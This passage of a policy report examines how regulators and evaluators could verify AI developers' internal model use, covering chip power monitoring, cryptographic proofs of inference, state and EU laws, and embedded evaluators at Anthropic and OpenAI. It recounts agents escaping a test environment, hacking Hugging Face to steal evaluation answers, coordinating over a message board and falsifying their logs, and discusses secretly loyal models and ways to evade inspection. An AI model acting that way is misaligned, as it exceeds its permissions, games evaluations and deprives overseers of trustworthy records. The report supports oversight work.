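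If that false-alarm rate held at a large company with 100,000 chips, an inspector would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Waiting until many chips raised the alarm together would remove most of them, but would also miss small jobs. The check also depends on a clean recording of the permitted work. Adding 18 contaminated samples to 340 good ones made it miss one hidden training run completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector would therefore have to control how the recording was made.

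Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. Measuring a whole building at once would be cheaper. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models that approach but assumes that the power supplies and any energy storage between the chips and the meter leave the signal unchanged.

A bigger difficulty is that these experiments treated training as the forbidden activity. This suits a treaty that bans training, but an AI developer trains models every day. A training run that gives a model a secret loyalty could draw the same current as one that improves its grammar, so an inspector at a developer needs to know which data and which model the chips were using.

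Devices on the network cables could provide that information. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes network taps that copy the data passing through the servers. The company would store the copies, and the verifier would receive only their hashes. The verifier could later pick records at random, and the company would have to produce them for examination in a secure room. These records would be more complete than a log written by the company's own software because the taps would also capture undeclared jobs. Cankaya regards totals, such as the FLOP used to train a model, as too coarse to expose secret development.

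The system is still a design, and it would produce ambiguous results. A hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches. Otherwise a company could dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, much as Volkswagen blamed technical problems for its cars' emissions.

### Proving which model ran

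A log may list a registered model as the source of work that a different model produced. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses three ways to check. An inspector can repeat the computation and compare the results. A chip with suitable security features can certify which software is running on it, a method called confidential computing. Or the company can supply a cryptographic proof that the named model produced the output, without revealing the model itself.

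*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that earlier systems for cryptographically proving a model's output took hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster prototype. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights (the numbers set in training). For each reply, it can then compute a proof that a model with those weights produced the text. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help check whether developers are complying with rules on the pace of AI development.

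Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model with 400 billion parameters. One H100 chip could prove about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and an ordinary processor could check a proof in 17 seconds. But proving a reply took 70 to 95 times as much chip time as generating it, and a request could contain no more than 1,024 tokens, far fewer than an AI agent uses in a long research task.

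The extra computing would matter less if inspectors asked for proofs of only a sample of replies. FlashProve can prove a reply after it has been generated, so inspectors could choose replies at random from the log. Proving one reply in a thousand would add 7% to 9.5% to the chip time spent on generating replies, which would just meet Cankaya's target of keeping the cost of verification below 10% of the cost of the hardware. Even a small sample could expose regular deception. If a substitute model had written 5% of the replies, 100 random requests would have only about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of missing it.

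FlashProve has shown that a company can prove which large model wrote a short reply. This does not rule out other models running, because an inspector cannot ask for a proof of a reply that is missing from the log. A model with a secret loyalty would also pass if the company had committed to its weights. Proofs of this type also do not reliably measure compute. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which a "hollow" model could pass earlier versions using little compute.

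### Renting chips and owning them

All of these methods work better if somebody outside the company knows how many chips it has. Wirecard's auditor could have written to the bank, and the closest equivalent to that bank for an AI developer is the cloud firm that rents it chips. A cloud firm has to record how many chips each customer used and for how long so that it can charge for them, but a developer with its own data centre keeps those records itself.

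| Evidence | Chips rented from an independent cloud firm | Chips in the developer's own data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | The cloud firm's contracts and invoices | The chipmaker's sales records; an inspector's count |
| Hours of use | The cloud firm's billing records and meters | The developer's own records, unless an inspector installs meters |
| Electricity | The cloud firm's readings for each server | The power company's bill for the whole site |
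| Work done | Mostly the developer's logs | The developer's logs |

An invoice from a cloud firm would be hard to forge without an accomplice there, but it reveals little about what the chips did. If the developer has reserved a whole building for a year, the firm will bill it for every hour, whether the chips are busy or idle. The developer may also rent from several firms and leave one off the list it gives to inspectors. An auditor could look for the missing firm in the developer's payments. At $2 per chip-hour, the unexplained 3.6 million chip-hours would cost $7.2 million a month. Hidden work on chips the developer already owned would add little to its costs except electricity, so an auditor would find no such payment.

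Invoices could also help to check what developers publish. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how much of the computing used to run models inside the company goes to internal models and how much to public ones, as a monthly average in FLOP, chip-hours or tokens. A cloud firm's records could show whether a developer had left chips out of the total, but they could not confirm how the total was divided.

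Cloud firms are not always independent of their customers. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's main supplier of computing and its largest investor. Google designs AI chips, runs its own data centres and owns Google DeepMind, so an outsider seeking independent evidence of its computing use would have to turn to its chip manufacturers and electricity suppliers.

Renting servers from a cloud firm also preserves some staff oversight. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could be ready sooner than any technical method, though their value depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. A highly automated AI developer would have few employees left to interview. But an executive who wanted to hide a group of rented servers from inspectors might need help from the cloud firm's technicians, who do not work for the developer. The technicians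 could report that the servers existed even if they did not know what was running on them.

A developer can avoid its cloud firm's records by moving its work into its own data centres, but not quickly or secretly. A data centre for 100,000 chips takes many months to build and uses as much electricity as a small city, so a regulator would have time to notice the site and require independent meters before it opened.

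## California's SB 53 and other laws on regulators' access to internal AI use

A regulator can make a developer install electricity meters or open its logs only if a law gives it that power. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American law of its kind for the most advanced AI models. New York and Illinois have adopted much of it, and the European Union has its own rules. The American laws mostly require developers to describe their own risks and give officials few ways to check what the developers write.

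### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a company cannot avoid the law by dividing training into stages. But the main duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company that was funded by investors and used its best model only internally might have too little revenue for these duties to apply.

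These are the main reporting duties in the law's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces:

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Report on a new model | All frontier developers | By the time outsiders can use the model | The public |
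| Summary of risk assessments of internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |

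The framework and the summaries concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

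Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally", though the law does not define "extensively". Because the company must follow its own framework, it has a reason to promise little in it.

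The quarterly summary has a similar weakness. A developer must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such a duty rewards companies for assessing less, or less rigorously.

The three months between summaries can also be long enough for a company to start using a model internally and then announce it. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. The paper recommends a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, with evidence about insider threats going confidentially to regulators.

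### What California can see and do

According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers submit incident reports and summaries of internal use through a confidential portal. Only officials with a specific need may read the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them under California's records law. The state may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the summaries are not on the list of documents it may share this way. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions hard to understand, because these summaries are among the most likely sources of information that matters for national security.

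SB 53 does not let the office enter a building, question an engineer, test a model or demand the full assessment behind a summary. A company that redacts a published document must keep the original for five years, but the law does not expressly entitle the state to read it.

The law does prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, only the attorney general can sue over a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in late November 2026. At that rate, the maximum fines for 50 violations would equal 0.1% of a year's revenue. A defiant chief executive could treat the fines as a business expense, though a public lawsuit might worry investors and customers far more than the fines would.

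The chief executive in the earlier example could probably have the next model trained to secretly favour his interests without having to report it under SB 53. A hidden loyalty is not in itself a weapon, a cyberattack or a crime, and a model that obeys the head of the company has not obviously evaded its developer's control. The model's deception of the company's own testers might count as an incident, but only if it also demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the company's framework promised that two engineers would review every change to the training data, he would break it by skipping that review, though somebody would have to show that the change had taken place.

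In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) defends the law as a first step. Ziosi argues that it makes sense to begin by collecting evidence because AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones may leave people unprotected. But Ziosi also wants California to strengthen outside evaluation, obtain fuller reports of serious incidents, and prepare for AI research that runs without people.

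### The Hugging Face hack

The first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. The agents escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the evaluation. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Some agents also falsified parts of their own activity logs, which is a good reason to keep agents from writing the records that inspectors will use.

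Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report anything. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to produce it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought that the breach arguably met some of these conditions but doubted that it met all. Without a detailed report, officials would often be unable to tell whether the law required a company to report an incident.

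At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said it was unclear whether anybody was complying with SB 53. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That fairly describes the text, but many people would expect an AI safety law to cover models that break out of a test and attack another company.

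In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had once opposed, to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. That definition would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face hack, but not an executive altering his own company's model.

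Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He then sued OpenAI over the hack, CalMatters reported in November (*California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Bonta accused OpenAI of making agents without the necessary "safeguards and monitoring" (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026).

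California can therefore demand evidence through an investigation, even though SB 53 gives it no right to inspect. But Bonta was responding to a hack that the victim had already announced. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. A secret change to a model has no outside victim to announce it, so the attorney general would probably have to learn of it from an employee.

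### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same provisions on internal use as SB 53, but it shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It also requires large developers to register by filing a statement with the state before developing or operating a frontier model in New York, and to renew it every two years. Kwon and Casper point out that officials can learn from this which companies to watch, but not which models those companies use internally. They found no provision in either law for independently verifying the reports. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's office, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

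Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), it requires regular summaries of risks from internal use and sets the same incident-reporting deadlines as New York's law. From January 2028, large developers must also pay for an independent audit every year. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

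The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is earlier than the signed act, describes the audit in detail. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, and must assess the company's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company can require the auditor to read material on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking.

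The audit would improve on a summary that nobody checks. But the company chooses its own auditor, as Wirecard did, and the audit mostly tests whether the company has followed its own framework. The state would also see less than the auditor, because the engrossed bill lets the company redact the report before officials read it. An auditor who found something alarming in a restricted file might be unable to show it to anyone with the power to act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the maximum penalties at the same level as New York's.

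### Does the EU Act cover models that stay inside the company?

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for the AI systems built from them. The duties for a model begin when its developer places it on the European market. The duties for a system can begin when somebody puts it into service, including for "own use". The rules for models therefore seem not to apply to a model that a company never sells, unless internal use counts as placing it on the market.

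Kwon and Casper think that the EU AI Act usually covers models used only inside the company that developed them. They rely on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal research agent needs tools, permissions and connections to the company's servers, which would normally make it a system. The Act exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research, but in their view a company that uses AI to speed up the development of commercial models could not claim this exemption.

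The best argument on the other side comes from the same recital, under which the duties should not apply to a developer's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim that its research model fits this description. Regulators could answer that a model that writes the code for the next product and trains it is essential to providing that product. An American company might add that it uses the model only in the United States. Kwon and Casper accept that nobody has yet tested where the main boundaries lie.

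The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers a model's whole life, including its development. Signatories must report serious incidents even with unreleased models, but they must submit a detailed report on a model's capabilities and safeguards only when they place it on the market. If a developer uses a model only internally, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures.

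Once a model is covered, the EU AI Act gives regulators much stronger powers than the American laws do. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents and conduct its own evaluations of a model, with access to source code if necessary. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same fines apply to a company that gives misleading answers or refuses access. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

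| Law | Coverage of internal use | Power to demand or inspect | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries, normally quarterly | None in SB 53; subpoena in an investigation | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE | Summaries, normally quarterly | Registration of developers; no inspection | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Regular summaries | Annual private audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
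| EU AI Act | Disputed for models never sold | Documents and model evaluations on request | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper compared SB 53, RAISE, the EU rules and a federal bill in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. They found that all four adopted assumptions from the regulation of ordinary products, which a company develops, tests and then sells.

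They call one gap "scope ambiguity." Engineers may try a model in one experiment, then let it fix code, and eventually rely on it for most of their work. Nobody has to announce when testing ends and use begins, so the company can decide when the model falls under the rules.

They also found that the laws rely on assessments at fixed points, although internal models keep changing. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company has nothing to disclose if each change is immaterial under its own criteria. More frequent reports would help a little. A better trigger would be the total change since the last assessment, measured by added training or new permissions, because splitting the work into many small changes would not lower that total.

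The remaining gap is the regulator's lack of information. Officials may need to know how much computing power a company used, or what a model can do, to show that the law applies, but they may have no power to demand those facts until they have shown that it does. Registering companies solves only part of this problem. A regulator also needs a list of internal models and some evidence that the list is complete, which the records of chips and electricity described earlier could provide.

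### Federal bills

Senators introduced the federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused would be banned from deploying its models, but the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer that used its model only internally could therefore break the law for years without facing the ban.

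In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That standard protects companies from arbitrary orders, but officials would struggle to meet it without already having good access to the model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

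SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal law could leave regulators with less access than they have now. Mission Local reported in September that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were meanwhile adopting a self-regulatory safety framework from President Donald Trump.

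### What stronger access would involve

Lawmakers could give regulators progressively stronger forms of access:

| Access | What an official could do | How an evasive leader might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Records on request | Demand a particular document or log entry by a deadline | Read the request narrowly and prepare the answer |
| Live read-only access | Search logs, lists of models and chip use at any time, without being able to change them | Show the official a filtered copy |
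| Unannounced inspection | Arrive without warning, question staff, copy data and test models | Lock the computers or move the work elsewhere |

Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers because officials often don't know which details they need until after an incident. After the Hugging Face hack, for instance, outsiders wanted to know how secure the test environment had been and whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. But requests help only when officials already suspect something. An official with live access could look for unexpected training runs without waiting for a tip. The company should not be able to see the official's searches, since an evasive executive could learn from them what to hide next.

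Unannounced inspections would let officials check whether the live data were genuine. They could pick a server, ask the engineers in the room what it was doing, and compare the answer with the log. A highly automated AI developer might have few engineers to ask, so officials would need to be able to query the servers directly.

### How Uber deceived and obstructed officials

The ride-hailing company Uber evaded both kinds of access. When it began operating in cities without permission, inspectors tried to catch its drivers by ordering rides. The New York Times revealed in 2017 that Uber used a tool called Greyball to identify them. Staff looked for accounts that often opened the app near government offices, and for payment cards linked to institutions such as police credit unions. Tagged officials saw a false version of the app that showed imaginary cars or none. Portland's transportation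 bureau found that Uber had refused 29 ride requests from the bureau's enforcement officers in two weeks of December 2014.

Uber could deceive the inspectors because it could tell who they were, even though they were using the real app on their own phones. Live access to an AI developer's systems would be easier to falsify, since the regulator would log in through an account the company had created for it. The company could hide the altered training run from that account. Checking the data against the log roots that outside witnesses hold would expose the omission, but it would not reveal a run that the company had never logged.

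Uber also prepared for raids on its foreign offices. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that staff there could page a team at the San Francisco headquarters to lock their computers remotely. When about ten investigators from Quebec's tax authority entered the Montreal office with a warrant in May 2015, the team logged off every machine, and the investigators left without the records they wanted. Uber used the system, known as Ripley, at least two dozen times in 2015 and 2016.

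A Quebec judge found that Uber's conduct had all the characteristics of an attempt to obstruct justice. Uber said that every international company needs to protect its data, and remote locking has legitimate uses, such as securing a stolen laptop. Uber also said that it cooperated with valid searches. It told the court that it had deleted nothing, and it complied with a second warrant that expressly covered the files.

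Surprise was not enough in Montreal because the records were on computers elsewhere and the company controlled access to them. An AI developer could lock out inspectors just as quickly, and its AI agents could do it without anyone paging headquarters. A law on inspections would have to cover data wherever the company stored it. It should also require a second copy of the logs outside the company's control, so that an executive would gain little by locking the office computers.

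Obstruction should also carry its own penalty, so that a company could not gain by committing a minor offence to hide a serious one. EU competition law already does this. In 2008 the European Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million for breaking a seal that inspectors had placed overnight on a room of documents, and it did not have to prove what anyone had done inside.

### Objections to stronger access

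States may lack the staff to use stronger powers. Arnold and Llerena argue that states often do not have the resources, expertise or political legitimacy to handle national-security questions, and they expect the federal government to lead on them. Hiring is difficult because AI companies want the same experts. One person who worked on Ziosi's report has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic and a third joined OpenAI.

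Funding is the easier part of the problem. New York and Illinois both charge developers for the cost of running their laws, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). States could also share a team of inspectors, which would be simpler because their laws use the same basic definitions. A state that waited to seek access until it had enough experts could leave them with nothing to examine. Wirecard's regulators had skilled staff but still failed because they lacked evidence.

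Companies also have good reason to fear leaks. A permanent connection to a regulator would give foreign spies another target, and officials who could copy a model's weights could leak the company's most valuable asset. But an inspector looking for a secret training run mostly needs logs, lists of models and chip records. The company could keep the weights on its own machines and let inspectors run tests there. Limits on copying are reasonable as long as the company cannot use them to stop an inspector from preserving evidence of a crime.

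The most serious objection is that a government might misuse its access. Officials could pass secrets to a favoured competitor, punish a company for its politics, or learn how to demand a model loyal to themselves. Regulators have abused their position in less dramatic ways. BaFin's staff, for example, traded securities linked to Wirecard while the agency was supervising it. Read-only access would prevent officials from changing a model directly, and an independent body could log their searches. Warrants are a further safeguard. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), workplace inspectors generally need one if the owner refuses them entry. A judge can issue it without telling the company in advance, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

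These safeguards would help less if the chief executive and the government were working together. SB 53 does not treat lawful federal government activity as a source of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A chief executive building a secretly loyal model for federal officials might use such a contract to deny California access. Dividing access among several governments would make this harder, because the executive would need all of them to cooperate.

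## Outside evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI

SB 53 doesn't give California officials the right to enter an AI company's offices, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI invited some outside evaluators to work inside theirs. These embedded evaluators have access similar to an employee's, so they can examine the data behind a company's claims and question the engineer who produced it. But they work under contracts that the company can decline to renew.

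### From pilots to pledges

Until 2026 most outside evaluators tested a nearly finished model through an external connection shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, criticises this practice in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. They also reveal little about a company's own monitoring, and a model may detect that it is being tested, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests.

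The nonprofit evaluator METR tried a broader approach with four companies in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and could publish only the non-public information that the companies approved.

The first embedded assessment took place in March. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face hack, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. They could not query the model involved or directly open the relevant infrastructure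 data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to a more permanent arrangement. He pledged to give a team "ongoing, employee-like access" to verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei compared the team to the supervisors whom regulators embed in banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September.

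Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the Accord as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That is a much weaker promise than employee-like access, because a company could arguably keep it by hiring a firm to test one finished model. The difference mattered in November, when OpenAI presented its own programme as fulfilling the Accord.

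### The terms at each company

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Evaluator | Staff and duration | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models and safety practices |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
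| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in one large training run; OpenAI's monitoring |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models during training |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team received company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can, however, require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, get less access and more limited publishing rights.

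OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets a separate scope for each evaluator. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported in September that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A delay makes sense if a report would show attackers an unfixed security hole, but it needs a firm limit, or the company could postpone an embarrassing report until people lost interest.

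Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request the redaction of evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. It calls this "meta-transparency."

Under a rule quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also agreed not to publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from having office gossip published. But at Volkswagen the decisive information came from an employee who ignored the company's script. OpenAI could keep a similar disclosure out of Apollo's report until Apollo found its own proof,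 though Apollo could still use the disclosure to decide where to look.

The evaluators also have different financial relationships with the companies. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Apollo Research asks for market-rate payment that never depends on the results, and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Goodfire's findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that looks a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion but Goodfire rejected the idea.

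Either chief executive could easily end his company's arrangement. Amodei made his commitment unilaterally, so no other party can hold him to it. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce will expire, and OpenAI could respond to a harsh report by not arranging another pilot.

The evaluators at OpenAI, working within their agreed scopes, would also miss the secret model change in the earlier example. Apollo is looking for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, but a model with a hidden loyalty to the chief executive would be doing what its most powerful developer intended. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, but the secret change needed only a small, short run. The METR team at Anthropic would have a better chance of finding it, because an evaluator with an employee's access could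 open the post-training records without first explaining why.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a large study based on this kind of access, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The size of the speedup also indicates how soon staff oversight may need a substitute.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and data on how employees used AI. Some of the scores were for models that Anthropic had never released. METR neither requested nor received access to these models. Anthropic could refuse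 individual requests for information.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

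| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the third row comes from changing assumptions such as how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The lower figure in the last row might mean that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

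METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic now makes progress twice as fast as before, AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, and without AI the company would make progress at 1.2 times its old pace. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

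In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees gave a much higher average estimate, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR gave these estimates little weight. An engineer who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for chips to run it, and the result may be useless.

### Redacting the evidence

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." For example, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating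 further over the next year, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

The study behind this report began two months before Anthropic announced its narrow redaction right in October, so the new terms did not apply. METR states that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information". In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used the right and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The heavy redactions are therefore poor evidence about how the October terms will work.

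Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is plausible, because competitors would want a precise account of what speeds up AI research, and publishing one might accelerate the whole industry. But the same reasoning would justify withholding almost anything of interest in a study of research speed. Anthropic could have shown the full version to a second evaluator or a government agency without giving it to competitors. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, and wants Congress to subpoena the original.

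Even the evidence METR managed to publish let outsiders check Anthropic against its own rules. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the study, compared that evidence with Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. She concluded that the company seemed to have crossed it already. If METR had published only a verdict that the risks were low, outsiders could not have made that comparison.

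### Has METR contradicted its host?

METR's record before October is mildly reassuring about its independence. In May it published a review of a risk report in which Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it. A central piece of evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff, which METR considered too small and too badly framed to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because later tests, including its own, had shown that the model was not capable enough.

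Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR published a second review to cover them while advising readers to consult the original. The second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence and that METR had not considered whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

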